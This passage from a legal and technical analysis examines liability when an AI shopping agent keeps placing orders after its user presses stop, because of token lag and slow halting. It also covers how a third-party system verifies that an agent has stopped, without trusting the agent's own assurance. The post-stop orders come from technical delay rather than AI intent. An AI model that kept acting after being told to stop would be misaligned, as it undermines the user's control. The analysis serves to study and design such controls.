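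| US business payment or wire | Notice that gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order | Payer, if the bank had already accepted the order | Payer or bank, depending on whether ten minutes was enough |
| EU card | Notice to the bank, or possibly the earlier withdrawal of consent | Uncertain | Bank |
| EU payment initiation service | Withdrawal of consent from the service | Bank refunds; platform compensates it if liable | Bank refunds; platform compensates it if liable |

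## Should the loss fall on the platform that controls the delay?

If Dana cannot recover all her money from her bank or a merchant, she may try to recover the rest from a company that could have made her stop command work sooner. If she paid by debit card, the rest is probably the $600, because the bank should restore the $250 unless she benefited from the second order.

### Who controls which part of the delay

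Up to three companies control the lag, and any of them could have prevented the $600 order.

| Company | What it controls | What would have prevented the 14:12 order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | How quickly its machines stop sending requests, and when it asks for revocation | Halting the agent at 14:00 |
| Operator of the authorization server | Token lifetimes, and how quickly it publishes revocations | Issuing five-minute tokens |
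| Accepting service | Whether and how often it checks a token's status | Checking the status, if the server had also revoked the access token |

The operator of the authorization server sets how long tokens last, and that operator is usually not the platform. A common argument for making the platform pay is that it chooses token lifetimes, but this holds only if the platform runs the server itself.

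A better argument for placing the loss on the platform is that Dana's agent ran on the platform's own machines, so the platform could have stopped it from sending requests without anyone's cooperation. Halting the agent would also have kept it from typing her card number into another shop's checkout page, which neither a shorter token nor a status check could do. The argument weakens if the agent runs on the user's own computer, or if a sub-agent at another company holds its own token. In those cases, a platform that halts its own processes at once may have done all it can.

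### What the providers' terms provide

The large providers' standard terms put most of this risk on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on "dots and related agentic features" that makes the user responsible for the actions these features take on the user's behalf, including purchases. The user must set appropriate limits, monitor the accounts involved, and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment provider. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also make the user responsible for all activity under the account.

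Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning things the service does on the user's behalf, and warn that Actions may not operate as the user intended. The user must also compensate Anthropic for losses that arise from Actions. If a merchant sued a platform with such a clause over an order that Dana refused to pay for, the platform might ask her to cover the cost.

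Business customers accept similar terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for the fees the account incurs. The AWS (2026) customer agreement makes the customer responsible even for activity it never authorized, except for whatever AWS's own breach caused. Terms that Google (2026) filed for British public-sector buyers make the customer responsible for the security of its API keys and for any use of its account.

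| Agreement | Limit on the provider's liability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' payments for the service or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees |
| AWS | 12 months' payments for the services involved |

If Dana paid $20 a month, the first limit would allow her at most $240 and the second $120, against a loss of $600.

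The agreements have no special rule for charges on a deleted key, so the general rules on fees apply. Under AWS's agreement, a customer pays for any use even after the agreement ends, and the limit on liability does not reduce the bill. The Mexican team that faced $82,000 in charges on a stolen Gemini key usually spent $180 a month. For a firm in that position, a liability limit of 12 months' usual fees would be $2,160. On terms like AWS's, that limit would cap the damages the firm could claim without reducing the $82,000 bill. AWS may choose not to bill for use after it suspends an account, but deleting one key does not suspend the account.

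Most notice clauses concern break-ins. Anthropic's business customers must report a compromised account promptly, and its consumers must report unauthorized access immediately. A Google public-sector agreement requires prompt notice of unauthorized use. These clauses may not cover an agent that its user has merely dismissed. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* are broader because they also require an advertiser to tell OpenAI when someone's access "should be disabled" for any reason.

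The method of giving notice can matter more than the duty. Anthropic accepts formal notices from businesses by email, and they take effect on receipt. AWS accepts them only by fax, personal delivery, courier, or registered or certified mail. A fax takes effect one business day after the customer sends it, so a fax sent on Friday afternoon takes effect on Monday. AWS's emails to customers take effect when AWS sends them, even if they never arrive. A customer who deletes a key in AWS's console could argue that the deletion is an ordinary instruction, not a formal notice, so it needs no fax.

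In the account, security and liability clauses of their agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS do not promise a maximum time between a stop command or key deletion and the end of access.

### Breach of contract

To sue for breach, Dana needs a promise that the platform broke. OpenAI and Anthropic supply their consumer services "as is", which makes such a promise hard to find. Business customers may have more to rely on. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation described a stop control as immediate and an agent kept ordering for 12 minutes, OpenAI would arguably be in breach of that warranty. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so a customer would have to confirm that it still contains the warranty.

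Under settled law, American courts also read a duty of good faith into contracts, but that duty cannot contradict an express term. Dana would argue that a company offering a stop button must make a reasonable effort to act when it is pressed. No term in the OpenAI or Anthropic agreements contradicts that, but none specifies how fast the company must act.

Dana also has arguments against the responsibility clauses. OpenAI's users are responsible for transactions made "on your behalf", and Dana can reply that nothing the agent bought after 14:00 was on her behalf. The clause about account activity has no such limit. But a clause that makes the user responsible may mean only that the user, not the company, is responsible to outsiders. It does not plainly release the company from liability for its own breach.

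Her damages may be small in any case, because settled law requires her to take reasonable steps to reduce the loss. If the merchant takes the goods back and she pays $25 for postage, her claim is for about $25, well below every limit in the table. The limits matter when nobody will take the purchase back, as with a nonrefundable flight or a cryptocurrency transfer.

Courts do not enforce every limit on liability. California law, which governs OpenAI's consumer terms, does not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or willful injury. AWS's terms for customers in the European Union also lift the limits for gross negligence. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms protects consumers from standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance between the parties. But an engineer's ordinary misjudgment about how quickly an agent would halt is unlikely to count as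 fraud or gross negligence.

OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration for most disputes but allow individual claims in small claims court, which is probably where a $600 dispute belongs.

### An agent's duty to obey

If the platform is Dana's legal agent, she has a stronger claim. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and follow the principal's instructions, and the platform would have breached that duty when it placed the order at 14:12. The section does not mention carelessness, so the platform could not easily defend itself by showing that its systems were as fast as its competitors'.

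If Dana has to pay the merchant because of the platform's apparent authority, she can seek the same sum from the platform.

The duty is settled, but its application to a company that hosts an AI agent is open to argument, and providers' terms do little to resolve it. AWS's agreement states that neither party is the other's agent, although such a statement is not conclusive. *The Agentic Shift* (2026), a newsletter from the advisory firm Trusted Agents, describes a report by Daniel "Dazza" Greenwood for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. Greenwood found that most consumer terms for leading AI models put the risk on users and generally accept no agency duties. Suppliers of legal software often accept a limited agency role, so the AI providers' refusal is a commercial choice rather than a technical necessity.

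Even if Dana wins on agency, she may not recover the full $600. The liability limit in Anthropic's consumer terms applies to claims in contract, in tort "or otherwise", and a platform with similar wording would argue that its limit covers her claim too.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

Negligence law requires reasonable care, and the firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects it to become a leading basis for claims about AI agents. The firm says the standard may rise quickly, so conduct that seems reasonable today may look careless once better practices are common. A plaintiff might also argue that an agent's design is defective because a safer one was feasible. That argument would fit a stop button that revokes a refresh token but leaves the agent running, since the platform could have halted the agent.

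The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which people generally cannot recover in negligence for a financial loss unless it follows from an injury to a person or damage to property. American product liability law has a similar limit. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to a borrower who alleged that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change his loan. The claim arose from the mortgage contract, and the court would not let him use negligence law to add duties to it. Dana's complaint, that a company she had a contract with was slow to carry out her instruction, looks much the same.

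Dana probably has no contract with the authorization server's operator. To sue the operator anyway, she might cite *J'Aire v. Gregory*, a 1979 California decision. A county had hired a contractor to renovate an airport restaurant, and the tenant lost business because of the contractor's delay. The court let the tenant sue, even though the contractor's agreement was with the county. Dana would be asking a court to extend the law, because that contractor was working on one tenant's premises, while an authorization server may serve millions of people, and later California decisions have kept the exception narrow.

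According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create a new right to compensation, so Dana must still overcome the economic loss rule.

### False statements about deletion

A false statement can support a claim for purely financial loss. Google's dialog box for deleting a key, which Leon reproduces, includes the sentence "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." In Leon's tests, deleted keys kept working for up to 23 minutes.

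Under settled law, a business that carelessly gives others false information to guide their transactions can owe them compensation if they justifiably relied on it and lost money because of it. Reliance would be hard to prove for the charges run up during the delay. Leon found no way to make a key's revocation faster, so an owner who knew the truth might have run up the same charges. Reliance would be easier to prove for uploaded files, because an owner warned of the delay could have removed them before deleting the key, and anyone using the key in the next 20 minutes would have found nothing to copy. The owner would still have to put a monetary value on that loss.

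Fraud also requires that the company knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Google's initial decision to close Leon's report without a fix would be evidence of what it knew from then on.

The Federal Trade Commission can act, without proving intent, against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Individuals cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but many state consumer laws allow similar claims. A consumer agency could plausibly treat a button labeled "Stop" as a statement that the agent will stop, though no American decision appears to have applied these rules to a revocation delay.

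Describing the delay honestly is an easy precaution for a platform. Okta tells administrators in a support article that existing tokens remain valid, so a customer who had read it could hardly claim to have been misled. A shopping platform could display "Stopping. Some purchases may still go through in the next hour." That would weaken a misrepresentation claim, but it would not give the platform permission to keep ordering.

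### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products even if nobody was careless, and they cannot exclude that liability by contract with the injured person.

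The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover pure economic loss, so if Dana lived in Lyon, she could not use it to recover €600 spent on unwanted goods, no matter how long the stop button took to work.

She might use the directive if the agent deleted her family photographs at 14:12. She would have to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A user can reasonably expect a stop command to end deletions within seconds, but no court has decided how fast a stop control must work. A company that lost its customer records in the same way would have no claim under the directive, because it used the data professionally.

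### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Existing law gives Dana several arguments but no dependable remedy, which raises the question of what the rule should be. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) makes a well-known proposal to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, so that they have a reason to take the precaution.

For an accepting service, the expected loss on an order is

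expected loss = *p* × *V* × *s*

where *p* is the chance that the order comes from an agent whose user has already stopped it, *V* is the order's value, and *s* is the share of that value that nobody gets back. Checking the token is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the check. Judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison as a test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947.

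Suppose that with one-hour tokens, one order in 10,000 arrives after a stop, half the value of such an order is lost, and a check costs a tenth of a cent. The expected loss on a $600 order is 0.0001 × $600 × 0.5, or 3 cents, so the check is worth 30 times its cost. These inputs are invented to illustrate how one company's precautions affect another's. If agents order at a steady rate, the chance of an order arriving after a stop is proportional to the average lag.

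| What limits the lag | Average lag | Orders that arrive after a stop | Expected loss on a $600 order | Order value above which a check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 30 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 3 cents | $20 |
| Five-minute tokens | 2.5 minutes | 1 in 120,000 | 0.25 cents | $240 |
| Platform halts the agent | 1 second | 1 in 18 million | under 0.002 cents | $36,000 |

The platform's precaution is cheaper because it has to halt an agent only when the user presses stop, whereas a merchant has to check every order. With one-hour tokens, a million orders of $600 would include 100 that came after a stop, and $30,000 would be lost. Checking all million orders would cost $1,000.

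Setup costs strengthen the point for small merchants. If a shop had to pay a programmer $5,000 to connect its checkout to status checks, it would need about 172,000 orders of $600 to recover the money. A large retailer might take that many in a day, but a small shop may never reach that number.

The platform can also spread losses across its users. If those million orders came from 20,000 users, the $30,000 would add $1.50 a year to each subscription. But spreading is a weaker reason than control, because it would equally justify charging a large bank or retailer that had done nothing wrong. Spreading also makes cautious users pay for careless ones.

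The argument for leaving the loss with Dana is that she chose the agent, gave it her card and decided how much it could spend. A $500 daily limit on her card would have blocked the $600 order. If the platform paid for everything, users would have less reason to set limits. But a spending limit reflects how much she trusted the agent while she still wanted it to shop. She could not see how long the agent's token would last, had no access to the machine the agent ran on, and had already taken the one precaution the platform offered.

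A merchant has the last chance to prevent a loss, which matters a great deal for some purchases. A jeweler selling a $40,000 watch can reasonably wait for a status check or telephone the buyer, and so can a service about to delete a database or send money that cannot be recovered. In the table, a status check before the watch sale is worth its cost even if the platform normally halts its agents within a second. But a merchant cannot check an agent's status if it cannot tell that the buyer is an agent.

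On balance, the platform should bear the loss from orders that its own machines send after they have had a few seconds to halt. For large or irreversible acts, a service that could easily have checked for a revocation and didn't should share the loss. The user should bear losses from before the stop, and those from an agent she runs on her own computer. The liability of an authorization server's operator is harder to decide. A one-hour token may suit the photo-printing service OAuth was designed for, and the operator may not know that a shopping agent holds it. The operator should pay if it promised to publish revocations within a set time and didn't.

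### Contract terms that would settle the matter

A contract could put this division into effect without waiting for courts. Goodwin observe that payment statutes leave disputes between users and agent platforms to the common law, which decides them case by case on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A few definite terms would replace much of that inquiry. The times below are examples:

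1. **Notice.** A stop command takes effect when it reaches the system behind the stop button, or a telephone line or address that the platform lists for the purpose. The user does not have to send a formal letter as well.
2. **Halting.** The platform stops the agent's requests within 10 seconds and asks every authorization server involved to revoke its credentials within one minute.
3. **Maximum delay.** Every accepting service that has joined the arrangement refuses those credentials within five minutes of the stop.
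4. **Losses before notice.** The user bears them, up to the spending limit she set.
5. **Losses after notice.** The platform bears the loss from any request its machines send after the 10 seconds, and from any other request by the agent or its sub-agents during the five minutes. After that, an accepting service bears the loss from requests that reach it from elsewhere.
6. **Usage charges.** A provider does not bill for use of a deleted key after the maximum delay.
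7. **Limit on liability.** For these losses, the limit is the user's spending limit, not a number of months' fees.
8. **Returns.** The user cancels or returns what she reasonably can.

Under these terms, the platform would pay for both of Dana's orders, less any refunds, because its machines sent them long after the first 10 seconds. The platform would still pay if a sub-agent at another company had placed the $600 order at 14:03. If that sub-agent had placed it at 14:12, the merchant would pay, because it would have had seven minutes more than it needed to stop accepting the token.

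Platforms would resist the seventh term most, since it could raise a $240 exposure to several thousand dollars. They could respond with lower spending limits or charge more for higher ones, which would at least give users a price for the risk.

Dana and her platform cannot impose the third and fifth terms on a merchant that never agreed to them, but a marketplace or card network could require its members to accept them. Goodwin notes that large merchants can already shift the risk of disputed authorization to the platform by contract, while smaller ones seldom have the bargaining power. A small shop that had not agreed to the terms would keep its ordinary rights against Dana. She might have to pay the shop for the $600 order, but she could then claim the money from the platform under the fifth term.

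## How can anyone prove that an act came after the cut-off?

Suppose the platform accepts that Dana pressed stop but says the command arrived at 14:20, after the $600 order. Dana remembers pressing the button at 14:00. To settle the time, somebody has to compare records that several companies keep for their own purposes. The table lists the main record for each of the five moments in a stop.

| Moment | Main record | How it can mislead |
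|---|---|---|
| Dana presses stop | History on her phone or browser | Without a signal, the phone may have sent the command later |
| The platform receives the command | Platform's log of incoming commands | The time may be when the software processed the command |
| The bank or a merchant receives notice | Bank's call record, or merchant's log of revocation events | The bank may save its note well after the call begins |
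| A service accepts the last request | That service's request log | The entry may not identify the agent or its token |
| The last effect occurs | Delivery or settlement record | The effect may come from an order placed before the stop |

### What each record shows

The platform's log should show when the stop command arrived and every request the agent sent afterward. If one clock timed both, their order is easy to establish. But the platform can alter or delete its own entries, and it may owe Dana money if the log supports her claim.

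The authorization server's record is a useful check on the platform if another company runs the server. The platform asked for the revocation because Dana had pressed stop. If the server recorded the revocation at 14:00, the platform can't easily claim that her command arrived at 14:20, unless it had another reason to revoke the token, such as a routine sign-out.

The same record is weak evidence of when access ended. A platform can use the server's saved success code, 200, to prove that the server answered, but not that every server had stopped accepting the token. The body of the reply adds no evidence, because the application ignores it under the standard from Lodderstedt and colleagues.

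A self-contained token's issue and expiry times are set when it is issued, and pressing stop doesn't change them. Dana's token was issued at 13:40 and due to expire at 14:40, so the agent could have used it only between those times, give or take the few minutes' leeway that the JWT standard lets a service allow for inaccurate clocks. An issue time can be more revealing if it falls after the stop. A token issued at 14:05 would show that the authorization server was still granting access then.

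A security event message includes its time of issue and may also include the time of the event it reports, but neither shows when the message arrived. If a merchant's system was offline until 14:20, a message about a revocation at 14:00 does not show that the merchant had notice at 14:12. The merchant's log of incoming messages is a better record of when the message arrived.

Request logs can also be ambiguous, because one service may log when a request arrived and another when it finished. A slow request that arrived before the cut-off and finished after it would then appear on different sides of the cut-off in the two logs. A bank statement may give only the date of a card payment, while the bank's log of the merchant's payment request gives the time. A note of Dana's call may show only when an employee saved it, so a recording is better evidence of when she spoke and what she said.

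### When clocks disagree

Two times from different companies establish a sequence only if the gap between them is larger than the possible errors in both clocks:

later time − earlier time > error of first clock + error of second clock

If each clock could be wrong by two minutes, the gap between two logged times could be wrong by up to four. The $600 order was logged 12 minutes after Dana's stop command, so it must have come after the command. But it was logged only three minutes before her call to the bank, so it may have come after the call too. If the merchant's clock was four minutes behind the clock that timed the call, an order logged at 14:12 happened at 14:16 by that other clock, a minute after the call, and the bank might have to restore the $600.

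The bank's own record of the payment request would be a better comparison because the bank also recorded the call, though its card and telephone systems may use different clocks.

Zhu and Wang's system orders events without comparing clocks. Each service keeps its own events in order, and an event at one service counts as earlier than an event at another only if a chain of recorded messages or observations connects them. For example, if a merchant's log contains a revocation message followed by an order, the revocation came first, even if the merchant's clock was wrong.

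Dana's call might provide the same kind of link. If she complains about the $600 charge on the recording, the charge came before the complaint, which would help the bank.

### Google's "unknown" requests

Google's console puts refused requests from all deleted keys on one line of its traffic graph, labeled "apikey:UNKNOWN". Leon's team confirmed this by trying a key they had deleted days earlier. Its refused requests appeared on the same line as those from a key they had just deleted. Leon's best guess is that Google keeps a deleted key linked to its project in case the owner restores the key.

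An accepted request still appears under its own key, so the label should not stop an owner from proving that a particular key worked ten minutes after deletion. Refused requests are harder to trace. If an owner deletes one key at 14:00 and another at 14:05, then sees refusals at 14:10, the graph does not show which key Google has started to refuse, or whether the requests came from an attacker or from a forgotten program with an old key.

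The console does not show when a revoked key has stopped working everywhere. The owner can note the last accepted request, but the absence of later requests may mean only that nobody tried the key again.

### Connecting an order to a permission

Accurate times don't show which permission the agent used. Bucci observes that companies tend to keep records of permissions and actions in separate systems, with no verifiable link between them. A later review then cannot establish that a particular agent acted under a particular grant while the grant was valid. Sub-agents add to the problem because a short-lived one may shut down without leaving its records with anyone.

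Bucci describes a system that signed the permissions and the request as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to valid permissions, and the fix was one signature covering both. Such a signature could tie the $600 order to Dana's original approval. To show that the approval was still in force at 14:12, the merchant would also need a record of the token's status at that time.

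### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot be determined

Operators often want a yes-or-no answer to whether an agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang's system, published in September 2026, allows three answers.

| Finding | What the evidence shows | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped ("quiescent") | Every relevant service now refuses the ended permission, and the records account for what each accepted earlier | 6 |
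| Not stopped ("not quiescent") | Something specific remains open, such as a task or a message in transit, or a service accepted an action too late | 3 |
| Cannot be determined ("indeterminate") | Evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory, and nothing specific proves that work remains open | 2 |

Zhu and Wang do not allow either of the last two findings to be changed to the first on the basis of a timeout, repeated failed attempts to reach a service, a majority vote or the agent's own assurance that it has stopped. If a shop's system has sent nothing for an hour, it may have nothing left to do, or it may have lost its connection with an order from Dana's agent still in the queue. The platform could not tell which from the silence alone. If an order is still queued, the shop could process it when the connection returns.

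Elapsed time does rule out an old message if the service enforces a deadline, for example by refusing any message more than ten minutes old. This proof depends on the service applying its rule, which somebody can check.

"Stopped" also has a narrower meaning than a user might expect. In one test, the system accepted an action after the permission had ended but before the receiving service put up its barrier. The finding was still "stopped", because the service had a receipt for that action and would accept no more. If Dana's merchant had such a system, a finding of "stopped" at 14:40 would be consistent with the merchant having accepted both of her orders. It would mean that no third order could follow on the same permission, but it would not settle who pays for the first two.

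The tests covered 17 scenarios, including the seven runs that compared cancellation with a barrier. All 17 ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. Eleven produced one of the three findings, and the other six tested cancellation alone and the handling of invalid requests or records.

Zhu and Wang also wrote a checking program that shared no code with the system and had its own list of expected results. It agreed on all 17 scenarios and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately altered. The records contained digital fingerprints meant to expose changes, but Zhu and Wang recalculated these after each alteration, as a dishonest operator could. The checker therefore had to detect inconsistencies in the events themselves, such as a message that left after the point when no more could leave.

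No outside provider took part, so the results support the software's logic but do not show whether real merchants and banks could supply the records it needs. A company could also sign a false record, and as Zhu and Wang point out, a valid signature proves only who made a statement, not whether it is true.

### Who has to prove what

A court must decide a case even when a fact cannot be determined. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses on that fact, so the burden matters most when logs are missing or contradictory.

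For American consumer accounts, the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* (15 U.S.C. § 1693g) requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. If the transfer was unauthorized, the bank must prove that it met the conditions for charging the consumer any of the loss, including giving her the required disclosures. To charge her more because she reported a theft late, the bank must also prove that an earlier report would have prevented the extra loss.

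Under section 1693d of the U.S. Code, the documents that a bank must give a consumer, including statements, are enough to prove that a transfer took place unless other evidence contradicts them. The rule doesn't cover whether the consumer authorized the transfer.

Suppose the bank has no record of Dana's 14:15 call and refuses to restore the $250. Section 1693g does not specifically assign the burden of proving that a consumer withdrew an agent's permission. The better reading is that the bank must disprove the withdrawal, since it has to show that the transfer was authorized. A court may still expect Dana to produce some evidence of the call first, and a phone bill would be enough.

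The European rule is similar but, for now, worded more narrowly. Under Article 72 of PSD2, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2025), a payment provider must prove that a disputed payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Authentication means that the provider checked the customer's credentials, and an agent with Dana's card details might pass that check. But under the same article, a record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. The matching provision in British law is regulation 75, *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*.

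Article 55 of the replacement regulation, in the Council of the EU's compromise text, would require the provider to prove that the payment was "authorised", and even strong customer authentication would not necessarily be sufficient proof. Before deciding against a customer, the provider would have to invite her to explain what happened. If Dana's platform were a payment initiation service, it would have to prove authorization for its own part of the transaction, and its log of her stop command would be evidence against it.

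PSD2 will govern disputes for some time. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the new regulation on 1 December, with a final vote due on 14 December. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news report, the regulation will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, which means mid-2028 at the earliest.

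European customers also have a better chance of obtaining records. The European Banking Authority (EBA) expects banks to keep evidence of each payment's authorization, and cites technical rules that require logs with transaction numbers and timestamps. Article 70 of PSD2 gives a customer who reports a lost, stolen or misused card 18 months to ask the bank for the means to prove that she reported it. Anyone who dismisses an agent by telephone should ask for written confirmation before hanging up.

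In a dispute between Dana and a merchant, whoever relies on an agent's authority must ordinarily prove it. In *Farmers Auto. Inter-Insurance Exch. v. Little* (1942), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma said that the law does not presume agency, and that the party alleging it must prove both its existence and its extent. In *Buchoz v. Klein*, a Texas case from 1944, a man sued on a contract that someone else had signed in the defendants' names. He lost because he had no evidence that the signer had authority.

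Trial judges sometimes reverse this burden by mistake. In *Phoenix Western Holding Corporation v. Gleeson* (Arizona, 1972), the trial judge thought a company had to disprove its agent's authority, but the appeals court disagreed. North Carolina's model jury instruction, in the UNC School of Government's *Agency in Contract* (2019), likewise requires the plaintiff to prove actual or apparent authority.

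The rule helps Dana less than it seems to, because many American courts presume that an agency, once proved, continues until someone shows that it ended. A merchant could use earlier paid orders to prove the agency, and Dana would then need evidence of her stop command. She would also need evidence to sue the platform, because a plaintiff normally has to prove the breach. The platform has the best log, but small claims courts usually offer limited ways to demand documents, so a screenshot of the stop confirmation could be more useful to her than a legal right to the log.

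### The two records for the 14:12 order

If the platform is Dana's agent, its record of receiving her stop command and the merchant's record of accepting the $600 order would show whether the platform still had actual authority to place that order. If the recorded times are 14:00 and 14:12, the order came after the cut-off, because ordinary clock errors are smaller than 12 minutes. The merchant's record should also identify the token or the agent, in case the platform suggests that Dana placed the order herself. If the platform cannot produce its record, the authorization server's record of the 14:00 revocation is the best substitute.

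The debit card dispute requires a different pair of records, because authority there depends on notice to the bank. The bank would compare its record of the payment request at 14:12 with its record of Dana's call at 14:15, and based on those times, Dana would bear the $600. But 14:15 might be when an employee answered. If her phone bill showed that she dialed at 14:11 and waited four minutes on hold, she would also have a serious claim to the $600.
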